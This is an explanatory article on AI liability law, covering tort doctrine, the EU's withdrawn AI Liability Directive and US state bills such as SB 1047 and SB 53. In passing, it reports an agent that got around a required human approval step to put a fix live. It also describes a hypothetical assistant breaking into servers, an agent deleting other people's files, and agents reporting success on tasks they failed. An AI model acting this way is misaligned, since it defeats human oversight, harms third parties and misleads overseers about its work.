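# Why proposed AI liability laws stall, and what fills the gap

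## How liability law works and who could be sued when an AI agent does harm

AI liability law determines who pays when an artificial intelligence system causes harm. The subject has become more pressing with AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions in other software or in the world with little step-by-step human direction. An agent can send a payment, change a database or delete a file, and the loss may fall on someone who never dealt with the companies behind it. Since 2017, legislators in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere have proposed statutes to settle who should pay. Most failed because governments withdrew them, governors vetoed them, they stalled in committee, or legislatures removed the liability clauses. Victims therefore depend mostly on general law developed for careless driving, defective goods and broken contracts, and on any insurance the defendant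 has.

### What a liability rule does

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines the law of accidents as the rules that determine when a victim can recover losses from the injurer. Otherwise, the victim bears the loss. The payment itself only transfers money, but society gains because the prospect of paying gives potential injurers a reason to take precautions, as Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* explains.

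Regulators, unlike courts deciding liability claims, can act before anyone is harmed. They set requirements in advance and can forbid a product or fine a company that ignores the requirements. Fines go to the public purse, not to the victim. The best-known example for AI is the EU's AI Act, which contains extensive regulatory measures but does not address private-law liability, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). A company can owe damages even if it complied with every regulation, and breaching a safety regulation does not necessarily make it liable to a particular victim.

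Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that whether liability or regulation works better depends on four things: whether public authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run. A company that owns too little to pay damages ("judgment-proof"), or whose victims never learn who harmed them, has less to fear from lawsuits than from safety inspections.

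### The kinds of claim, and who has to prove what

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in that position would, and so caused damage for which the law allows compensation. Courts are much less willing to compensate pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property.

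Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of carelessness. Courts and legislatures have mostly kept strict liability for dangerous activities and defective products. An essay on tort theory reprinted by The Sedona Conference, an American legal research body, gives the usual defence of the fault standard, which is that anyone who leaves the house will sometimes harm someone else, and other people can fairly demand precautions but not perfection.

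Product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product. It is strict, meaning the claimant need not prove carelessness, but she must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. European countries began adopting such laws in the 1980s, partly because producers had become remote from the people who used their goods.

Vicarious liability is one person's liability for a wrong that another committed, as an employer's for an employee.

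The parties to a contract can agree in advance who will bear which losses. Under the doctrine of privity, generally only they can enforce the contract or owe anything under it, so an outsider cannot rely on promises two companies made to each other.

In return for a premium, a liability insurer promises to pay damages that the policyholder comes to owe other people, up to a limit and subject to exclusions. The policy does not make anybody liable, but it matters to claimants because a judgment against a small company may be worth nothing without it.

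In civil cases the claimant must normally prove each element of the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. To prove causation in negligence, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that harm of that sort was reasonably foreseeable, according to *AI and the Law* (2025) by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales.

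A legislature can shift the burden of proof with a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) suggests one for AI agents. If a claimant showed that an agent had departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, and that this had caused her injury, the court would presume that the developer was liable. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had met the applicable standards or, where none existed, that it had kept reasonable safeguards in place.

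A claimant's own fault can also bar recovery. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, Haykel notes, a claimant who was even one per cent at fault recovers nothing, and 33 states cut off recovery once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent. These rules matter more to people who use agents themselves than to bystanders, because a developer can argue that the user gave the instruction or handed over the password.

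### The parties in the chain

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 lawyers, officials and academics in 2026 to examine how private law liability applies to AI agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the parties largely by what each controls, a sensible approach because control is relevant to both duty and breach.

| Party | Role | What it controls |
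|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the underlying AI model | Training data and methods, safety tests, guardrails in the model, stated limits on its use |
| Software firm | Builds an agent on the model | The agent's standing instructions, its tools, its security, the points where a human must approve |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to use, usually in a business | The choice of task, the agent's access to systems and data, supervision |
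| User | Gives the agent its instructions | The wording of the task, approvals, monitoring while it runs |
| Third party | Suffers harm without a contract with the developer or the deployer | Almost nothing |

One company can fill several of these roles. A developer that sells its own agent directly to consumers is also the software firm, and a sole trader may be both deployer and user. Other companies may also be involved, such as the supplier of a tool that lets the agent operate a web browser, or the cloud provider that hosts the system.

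The Law Commission cites *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) as evidence that complicated supply chains are not a new problem. In that case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that allegedly held a snail, and the House of Lords held that the producer could owe her a duty of care even though she had no contract with it. However, the Commission says the duties each company in an AI supply chain owes are currently unclear.

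### Why agents are hard for these rules

The first difficulty is that no person chose the harmful act. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and the claimant must connect what it did to a person or a company. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), tort law has coped with AI so far because usually the user controlled the output, the developer could foresee the uses and harms, or both. If a user has a chatbot draft a contract and it contains errors, a court will probably hold the user responsible. With an agent, the user can have little control while the developer has little ability to foresee the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes the result as a harmful path that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee.

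IMDA's group heard of a real case in which an agent had fixed a bug in a company's software, but the head of engineering, who was supposed to authorise any change, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and put the fix live.

With older software, courts could examine the programmer's state of mind. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange, and the exchange wanted the trades reversed as an obvious mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program and held the trades binding. That approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but an AI agent may take a step that neither its programmer nor its user considered.

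A harm can be foreseeable in law even if nobody can explain how it happened. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passes every test and then injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Negligence does not require anyone to have foreseen the exact mechanism, and injury to a child is a foreseeable risk of a machine that moves around a home. The claim may well fail anyway, because the companies involved breached no duty if they took all reasonable precautions.

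IMDA's group reached a similar conclusion using a hypothetical assistant that breaks into a cloud provider's servers at midnight to sign its user up for a popular class. The break-in could have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. Three months later, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported an Australian case much like it. Lawyers call this kind of outcome, a harm for which no person is liable, a liability gap. The Law Commission rightly says that such a gap is not automatically a defect, since plenty of harm that humans do to one another also goes uncompensated.

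The number of companies involved is a second problem. IMDA's group thought that even when every fact is known, it may be unclear how to divide the blame among them. Axios observes that open models, which a business can download and build on, complicate the division further. The usual picture of a developer, a deployer and a user also assumes one agent, and Srinivasan (2026) argues that it already no longer fits systems in which agents from different providers work together.

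The developer and the other companies in the supply chain hold most of the evidence. A victim may need to prove why the system acted as it did, which the Law Commission says is difficult because the model is opaque even to its makers, expert witnesses are expensive, and the relevant data may be a trade secret. Little of the evidence is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Most of the agents did not disclose by default to users or third parties that they were AI, so a victim might not know that an agent was involved or whose it was.

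Records of the agent's run help where they survive. *Acting with AI* treats the log of exchanges between human and agent as the main evidence, from which a court could infer where the agent departed from the task the user authorised. But part of such a log is the agent's own account of what it did, which can be wrong. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) re-graded agents' saved work and found, for every model tested, cases where the agent had reported success on a task it had failed.

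A fourth difficulty is that an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. In the same study, Sediqin and colleagues ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, five times each under identical conditions, and sorted the results into pass, partial and fail. Depending on the configuration, between 18 and 46 per cent of tasks had results in more than one category. The steps an agent takes can also vary, which complicates auditing, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes.

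This turns the but-for question into a statistical one for the claimant. Suppose a software firm carelessly left out a safeguard, and an expert re-runs the task with and without it. The agent does the damage in 30 out of 100 runs without the safeguard and in 20 out of 100 with it. The safeguard would have prevented about 10 of the 30 harmful runs, so the chance that its absence caused this particular harm is roughly one in three. The claimant has shown that the firm was careless and that its carelessness raised the risk by half, but she has not shown that it more likely than not caused her loss. The ordinary test requires her to show that, though courts sometimes relax it.

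### The file-deletion case

In a hypothetical case, a software firm builds an agent on a developer's model and supplies it to a business, the deployer. The deployer tells the agent to tidy a shared file store, and the agent deletes files there that belong to other people.

Two of those people suffer losses, and neither has a contract with the developer, the software firm or the deployer. One is a company that loses €3 million in sales and business records that cost €200,000 to restore. The other is a private individual who loses personal files worth €5,000.

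## The European Union's proposals, from 2017 to the withdrawal of 2025

The two victims in the file-deletion case would face different rules in each of the EU's 27 member states, because liability for carelessness is a matter of national law. The EU can change that by passing a law. Normally only the European Commission, its executive, can propose one. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, must then both agree to it. The Parliament can ask for a proposal. The Commission can refuse but must give its reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

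### The Parliament's two requests and an expert report

The European Parliament made the first request in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of February 2017. Members argued that the traditional rules would no longer identify who should pay once a robot could make its own decisions. They asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and what they called a risk management approach, which holds liable whoever was able to reduce the risk, whether or not they were careless.

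The resolution also listed options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance, with a fund for uninsured damage. Another option was to recognise the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" that would owe damages themselves. Members did not endorse this option, and elsewhere in the resolution they insisted that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human. They were thinking mainly of machines with bodies, and the definition of a smart robot they requested included "at least a minor physical support", which a software agent lacks.

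The Commission then set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, made up of lawyers and other specialists. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (November 2019), found that national law already gave victims at least basic protection. The group saw no need to make AI systems legal persons, since the law can attribute the harm they cause to existing people or companies. It recommended strict liability only for technology that operates outside private settings and could typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. The operator would be liable, meaning whoever controls the technology's risk and benefits from its use. If a business used a system that another company continuously updated and supported, whichever of the two had more control over the risk would be liable.

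Other recommendations fit software agents better. The experts thought a business that uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it as it would be for the helper. The deployer in the file-deletion case would then be liable for the agent much as it would be for a clerk who emptied the wrong folder. They also recommended that producers build in logging where appropriate and proportionate, and that courts presume whatever the victim needed the log to prove if it is missing or she cannot get reasonable access to it.

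The experts also wanted the law to treat destroyed data as damage. Outside contract, this would apply only if someone had interfered with a property right, broken criminal law or another rule meant to prevent such damage, or intended harm. Our two victims probably could not rely on property rights in the storage medium, because their files were on someone else's hardware. They would have to persuade a court that national law protects the files themselves as property.

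In October 2020 the European Parliament made its second request, this time with a complete draft law attached. The resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), proposed a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. Its rapporteur, the member who steers a file through the Parliament, was Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right European People's Party. The Parliament passed it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

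The draft regulation applied to operators. An operator could be the business using the system or the company that kept supplying its data and support, unless product liability law already covered that company as a producer. The operator of a high-risk system would be strictly liable. It could not escape liability by proving that it had taken care or by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. Its only general defence was force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond its control. An annex would list every high-risk system, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months.

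The draft required operators of listed systems to carry liability insurance. In exchange, it capped what they could owe at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Each cap applied to all the victims of a single operation together, and if their claims exceeded it, each victim's payment would be reduced in proportion. Victims had 30 years to claim for death or injury. For property damage, they had ten years from the damage or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ended first.

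For every other AI system, the draft kept fault-based liability but reversed the burden of proof. The operator would pay unless it could show either that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge despite reasonable precautions, or that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed the updates. If a hacker had interfered with the system and the victim could not trace the hacker, or the hacker had no money, the operator would pay instead.

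A file-tidying agent would probably not have been on the high-risk list, so the deployer would have faced the milder regime. That would still have been a large improvement for the victims, because the deployer would have had to prove that it had taken due care, and they would not have needed to find out why the agent deleted the files. National law would have set the amount of compensation.

The caps would look less generous if the agent were on the list and all the losses counted. The two victims would together claim €3,205,000 against a cap of €1 million, so each would recover about 31 per cent. The company would get roughly €998,000 and the individual about €1,560, much less than if she had been the only victim.

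### The Commission's package of September 2022

The European Commission responded on 28 September 2022 with two proposed directives. A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law. One proposal revised the EU's 1985 rules on product liability. The other, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), covered claims based on fault. It would have let companies as well as individuals bring such claims against any defendant, for any damage that national law recognises.

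The Commission had dropped most of what the Parliament wanted. It proposed no strict liability, compulsory insurance or caps, and it did not reverse the burden of proof. In its consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly favoured strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission also argued that the AI products most dangerous to the public were not yet widely available. It put the question off to a review five years after the deadline for national legislation, which would have been at least seven years after the directive took effect.

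The European Commission's main economic argument for the AI Liability Directive was that, without EU action, companies would face 27 different liability regimes. The Commission estimated that common rules would add between about €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. The directive would have changed only two things, access to evidence and one part of the proof of causation.

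Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive would have let national courts order companies to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. The AI Act defines the high-risk category, which includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The order could have gone to the provider, usually the software firm or developer that puts the system on the market, or to the user, the directive's term for the deployer. The AI Act requires these companies to keep documentation and logs but gives victims no right to see them.

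Before suing anybody, a victim could ask a court to order a company to disclose evidence if the company had refused her own request and she had enough facts to make a claim for damages plausible. Once she had sued, she could obtain evidence from companies outside the case only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. The court could order no more disclosure than was necessary and proportionate, and it had to take account of trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care at issue unless the defendant proved otherwise.

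**Presumption of a causal link (Article 4).** A court would presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one, if three conditions held:

1. The defendant, or someone for whose behaviour it was responsible, had breached a duty of care whose direct purpose was to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The claimant had to prove this, unless the court presumed it because the defendant had withheld evidence.
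2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced what the system did or failed to do.
3. The claimant had proved that what the system did or failed to do caused her damage.

The presumption therefore covered only the causal link between a company's carelessness and the system's behaviour. In the Commission's example, a company fails to keep a system within its permitted area of operation, and the system then does damage outside that area. A court could reasonably think the failure had influenced what happened. Failing to file a document with an authority would not be enough for the presumption to apply.

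Further limits depended on the system and the defendant:

| Situation | Limit on the presumption |
|---|---|
| High-risk system, claim against the provider | The breach had to concern listed AI Act requirements: training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of faults |
| High-risk system, claim against the deployer | The claimant had to show that the deployer ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data |
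| Any high-risk system | No presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise |
| Any other system | The presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link |
| Private, non-professional use | The presumption applied only if the defendant had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so |

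The defendant could rebut the presumption in every case. The directive also left out cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it, because the Commission considered causation no harder to prove there than usual. It therefore suited agents, which act themselves, better than chatbots, though the Commission wrote it before agents were widely used.

### What the directive would have done for the two victims

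Article 3 would not have helped either victim, since an agent that tidies a shared file store is very unlikely to count as high-risk. They would have had to rely on national procedure to see the agent's logs, and would have lost the easiest way to establish fault, the presumption against a defendant that withholds evidence.

The victims would have had to prove fault in the ordinary way, for instance by showing that the software firm breached a duty of care by leaving out a confirmation step before bulk deletions. The court would then have asked whether the link between that omission and the deletion was excessively difficult to prove. The Commission named AI's autonomy and opacity as typical reasons for such difficulty, so the victims would have had a decent argument.

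The presumption in Article 4 could have changed the outcome in the earlier example of a missing safeguard. The chance that the omission caused the loss was about one in three, so the victim would lose under the ordinary test. Under Article 4, she would probably have met the second condition, because a breach that raises the risk by half is reasonably likely to have had an influence. The firm would then have had to disprove the link. The Commission's example of a successful rebuttal was proof that the fault could not have caused the damage, and a firm with those figures could not prove that. A national court might have accepted weaker proof, because the directive left the standard of proof to national law.

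National law would also have decided which losses could be compensated. The company's €3 million in lost sales would have been as hard to recover as before, even if the presumption helped it prove causation. For the individual, the larger obstacle was the cost of suing for €5,000. The directive would have helped by extending the EU's rules on representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many consumers, to claims like hers.

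Under the directive, neither victim would have recovered anything if nobody had been careless. This is the main criticism that Duffourc, a private law scholar, makes in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. She argues that the directive ignored the basic difficulty of AI cases, which is finding a legally responsible party who was at fault. She gives the example of opaque medical systems, where it is often unclear whether anyone was at fault.

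### From proposal to withdrawal

Parliament assigned the directive to its Legal Affairs Committee, again with Voss as rapporteur. Members suspended work on it until the EU had adopted the AI Act, whose definitions and duties the directive borrowed. In *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, a briefing for members, Madiega (2023) had already noted early questions about whether the proposal would be effective, how it fitted with the AI Act and how it would affect innovation.

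Governments took up the proposed directive again in 2024. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2024) lists it for a working party meeting on 17 May. On 24 July the European Commission circulated an amended text, *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024), which among other changes replaced "users" with "deployers". The same day, it sent governments an analysis of how the directive, the revised product rules and the AI Act fitted together.

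The Legal Affairs Committee commissioned its own impact study from the Parliament's research service, which published it on 19 September 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the file, the study recommended extending the rules to general-purpose AI and to software, combining fault-based with strict liability, and replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability in general. The law firm Covington & Burling pointed out that the committee did not have to follow this advice. The EU adopted the revised product liability rules as a directive in October, and a commentary on the legal site LexBlog suggested that this made a separate AI liability regulation less likely.

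The Council had asked governments to answer two questions by 11 October, one on how claimants should be able to identify the person liable and the other on the presumption of a causal link. The replies are in the Council of the EU's *Comments from Member States* (2024), dated 17 October, and a discussion paper followed for a meeting on 11 November. *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported the next day that France, Italy and Denmark had been particularly vocal at the meeting in trying to kill the proposal. Several other governments doubted that it added anything, and some wanted to wait until overlapping laws had taken effect.

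Voss kept working on the proposal. His committee discussed it on 5 December, when members disagreed about whether the EU should harmonise this area at all, and held a hearing on 30 January 2025. He planned to publish a draft report on 4 June, with a committee vote in January 2026 and a full Parliament vote in February. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing.

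On 11 February 2025, twelve days after the hearing, the Commission adopted its annual work programme and listed the directive among the proposals it would withdraw. Members of the Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee voted within days to keep working on AI liability, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*. In April, consumer and civil society groups, including the European Consumer Organisation and the Mozilla Foundation, urged the Commission to start drafting new rules immediately.

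The same consumer committee then took the opposite position in an opinion that called the directive premature and unnecessary at that stage and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* dates the opinion to 20 May. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, the Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the notice on 6 October 2025.

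### The reasons, checked against the dates

The Commission's official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose another approach. The record largely supports this reason. Open hostility in the Council had begun three months earlier. France, Italy and Denmark could not have blocked the directive by themselves, because a blocking minority requires at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and those three have about 30 per cent. The doubts that Bertuzzi reported among other governments therefore matter at least as much. Still, the Commission was making a forecast, since neither the Parliament nor the Council had voted and Voss had a timetable running into 2026. The consumer committee's opinion was consistent with that forecast, but it came three months too late to have influenced it.

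In 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave the Legal Affairs Committee further reasons for the withdrawal. She argued that the directive would have produced fragmented rules, and that the AI Act should be fully in place before the EU drafted new ones. Some governments had asked for the same delay in November. Her first reason is awkward because the Commission's main argument for the directive in 2022 was that it would prevent fragmentation. The text did set only minimum standards and let each country define fault, but withdrawing it left all 27 national regimes as they were.

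Voss told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that the "sudden U-turn" was likely the result of pressure from industry lobbyists, and that the Commission had "caved". CCIA Europe, a trade group for computer and communications companies, did welcome the decision, but Voss offered no direct evidence for his claim, and the reversal was less sudden than he suggested. Companies may well have lobbied national governments before the November meeting. In the Commission's earlier consultation, however, businesses, particularly smaller ones, had supported easing the burden of proof more than strict liability, and the Commission chose to ease the burden of proof.

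The drive to simplify EU law fits the timing better. The Commission presented the whole work programme as a way to reduce administrative burdens, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had just promised at the AI summit in Paris to "cut red tape". This helps explain why the Commission withdrew the proposal instead of leaving it stalled in the Council. But "red tape" does not describe the directive very well, since it created no new reports or inspections and would have mattered to a company only after someone had been harmed, a point Voss also made.

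In a speech at the same summit on 11 February 2025, JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked the EU's digital rules as barriers to innovation. The Commission adopted its work programme that day, but the speech could hardly have caused the withdrawal, because the programme had been in preparation for weeks and the governments' objections were months older. Duffourc makes the broader claim that the withdrawal came amid pressure from large technology companies allied with the new American administration. This is more plausible, since the American election was on 5 November 2024 and the Commission decided in February. But the governments that attacked the proposal in the Council six days after the election had already sent in their written comments in October, and Duffourc herself thinks the directive "was always on shaky ground". American pressure may have made it easier to give up on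 the directive, but the opposition in Europe came first.

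## American state bills from 2024 to mid-2026

State law governs most American claims for accidental harm, so AI liability came before state legislatures as well as Congress. Most of the state bills were safety measures that placed duties on developers and included little about victims. A smaller group would have changed who pays damages, either by making developers easier to sue or by protecting them.

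### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the best known of the safety bills. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

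Those duties concerned only "critical harms" that a model caused or materially enabled:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it
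- other harms of comparable severity

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. It would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace harmful actions to the model, which would have eased one of the claimant's usual problems of proof. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

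Only the state's Attorney General could sue for breach of these duties, and could ask for damages, punitive damages, a court order and a civil penalty. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. Penalties went to a state law enforcement fund, and the bill did not explain how any damages would reach the people harmed.

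Victims kept whatever claims they already had. The bill might have helped them indirectly, because California courts can presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety statute and caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent.

Two clauses were meant to stop companies from escaping payment. One voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation, or that shifted it to someone in return for access to the developer's products. The other directed courts to disregard the corporate structure if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged it to limit liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. These clauses addressed the problem of judgment-proof companies more directly than anything in the European Commission's 2022 proposal.

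The two victims in the file-deletion case would have gained almost nothing from SB 1047. Their combined loss is less than one per cent of the bill's damage threshold, and a missing confirmation step in a file-tidying agent has little to do with the critical harms the bill covered.

### How the August 2024 amendments narrowed it

An earlier version of California's SB 1047 required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and it let the state seek large penalties even if nobody had been hurt. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, objected to both provisions and asked legislators to remove or change them.

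Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin set out the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backed the bill. Developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. "Reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence, replaced "reasonable assurance". A court deciding whether a developer had met the new standard could consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and dropped a planned new regulator.

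The bill's supporters could then argue that it barely extended liability. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that developers already have to take reasonable care under ordinary tort law. This is a fair point about the standard of care, but the enforcement would have been new. A state prosecutor with access to the full safety protocol is a more formidable opponent than an injured person who has to find out how the model was tested.

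Anthropic came to think that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it had reservations. The Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm had occurred. In its August letter, Anthropic (2024) described this power as much narrower than before but still "a vector for overreach". OpenAI continued to oppose the bill.

California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate accepted the amended text on 29 August by 30 votes to 9 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry lobbied intensely against it.

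### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was still preparing its guidance.

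The objection about size had some merit, because a state agency could have updated the computing threshold from 2027 but not the $100 million cost threshold. A cheap specialised model would therefore have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. On its own, though, the objection is a reason to cover more models.

In his veto message, Newsom did not object to penalties, damages or suits by the Attorney General. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that there must be clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors". The message therefore gives no direct evidence that he disliked the bill because of liability, but it doesn't rule that out, since he may not have listed every reason.

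### SB 53, the successor

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to recommend AI rules, and Wiener wrote his next bill, SB 53, to match its findings, according to KQED. Anthropic supported SB 53, while large business and technology groups opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the published safety document, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It also kept enforcement with the Attorney General, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. But its main duties apply only to developers with large revenues. Committee amendments set the revenue threshold at $100 million a year, and by September it had risen to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* (2025).

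The law dropped nearly everything in SB 1047 that resembled a liability rule. It requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but it does not require them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm or forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The law also dropped the audits, the Attorney General's claim for damages, and the ban on contract terms that shift liability.

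The maximum penalty fell to $1 million per violation. For a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation.

SB 53 may still help an injured person, though she would have to sue under ordinary negligence law. If the developer published a safety commitment and did not keep it, she can cite the document to argue that the developer was careless.

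### New York and Colorado

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was scaled back in a similar way. The legislature passed the bill, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even then, only the Attorney General could enforce it, and the text expressly created no private right of action, which would have let injured people sue under the act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

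Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. A company that met the act's documentation and risk management requirements would get a rebuttable presumption that it had done so. Only the Attorney General could enforce the act, and it gave victims no right to sue.

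Polis signed the act with stated reservations, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, its sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, proposed a shorter replacement that would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for violations, so either could have had to pay the full amount. Technology companies objected, negotiations broke down, and legislators instead postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced the act with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. It mainly requires notices and explanations for people affected by automated decisions, and it drops the general duty of care.

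Colorado is the clearest case of legislators openly discussing a liability clause and then dropping it. In New York, the legislature had ruled out private suits before the governor began negotiating.

### Bills that would have changed liability directly

**Rhode Island.** State senator Victoria Gu's S 358 (2025) would have made developers strictly liable to people who were not using the system. The claimant would have had to show that the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a human had done it. The developer would then have had to pay if neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, worked with legislators in Rhode Island and New York on bills of this kind, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*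 (Munis, 2026).

The bill would have closed much of the gap that agents create. The victim in the missing-safeguard example would have had to prove that the agent deleted her files and that a human clerk who did the same would have been careless, but not that anyone's omission led to the deletion. If the deployer or the software firm could have foreseen the deletion, she would still have had to sue them for negligence. The bill never got out of committee.

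In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813, which would have created a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability in return for meeting stated conditions. The Attorney General would have approved private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers. A certified developer sued over personal injury or property damage could have used the certificate in its defence. Fathom, a non-profit, promoted the idea.

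The certification proposal would have told developers in advance what they had to do. But people harmed by a certified model would have borne the risk that the certifier's standards were too low, and certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. The proposal stalled in the state Senate in 2025.

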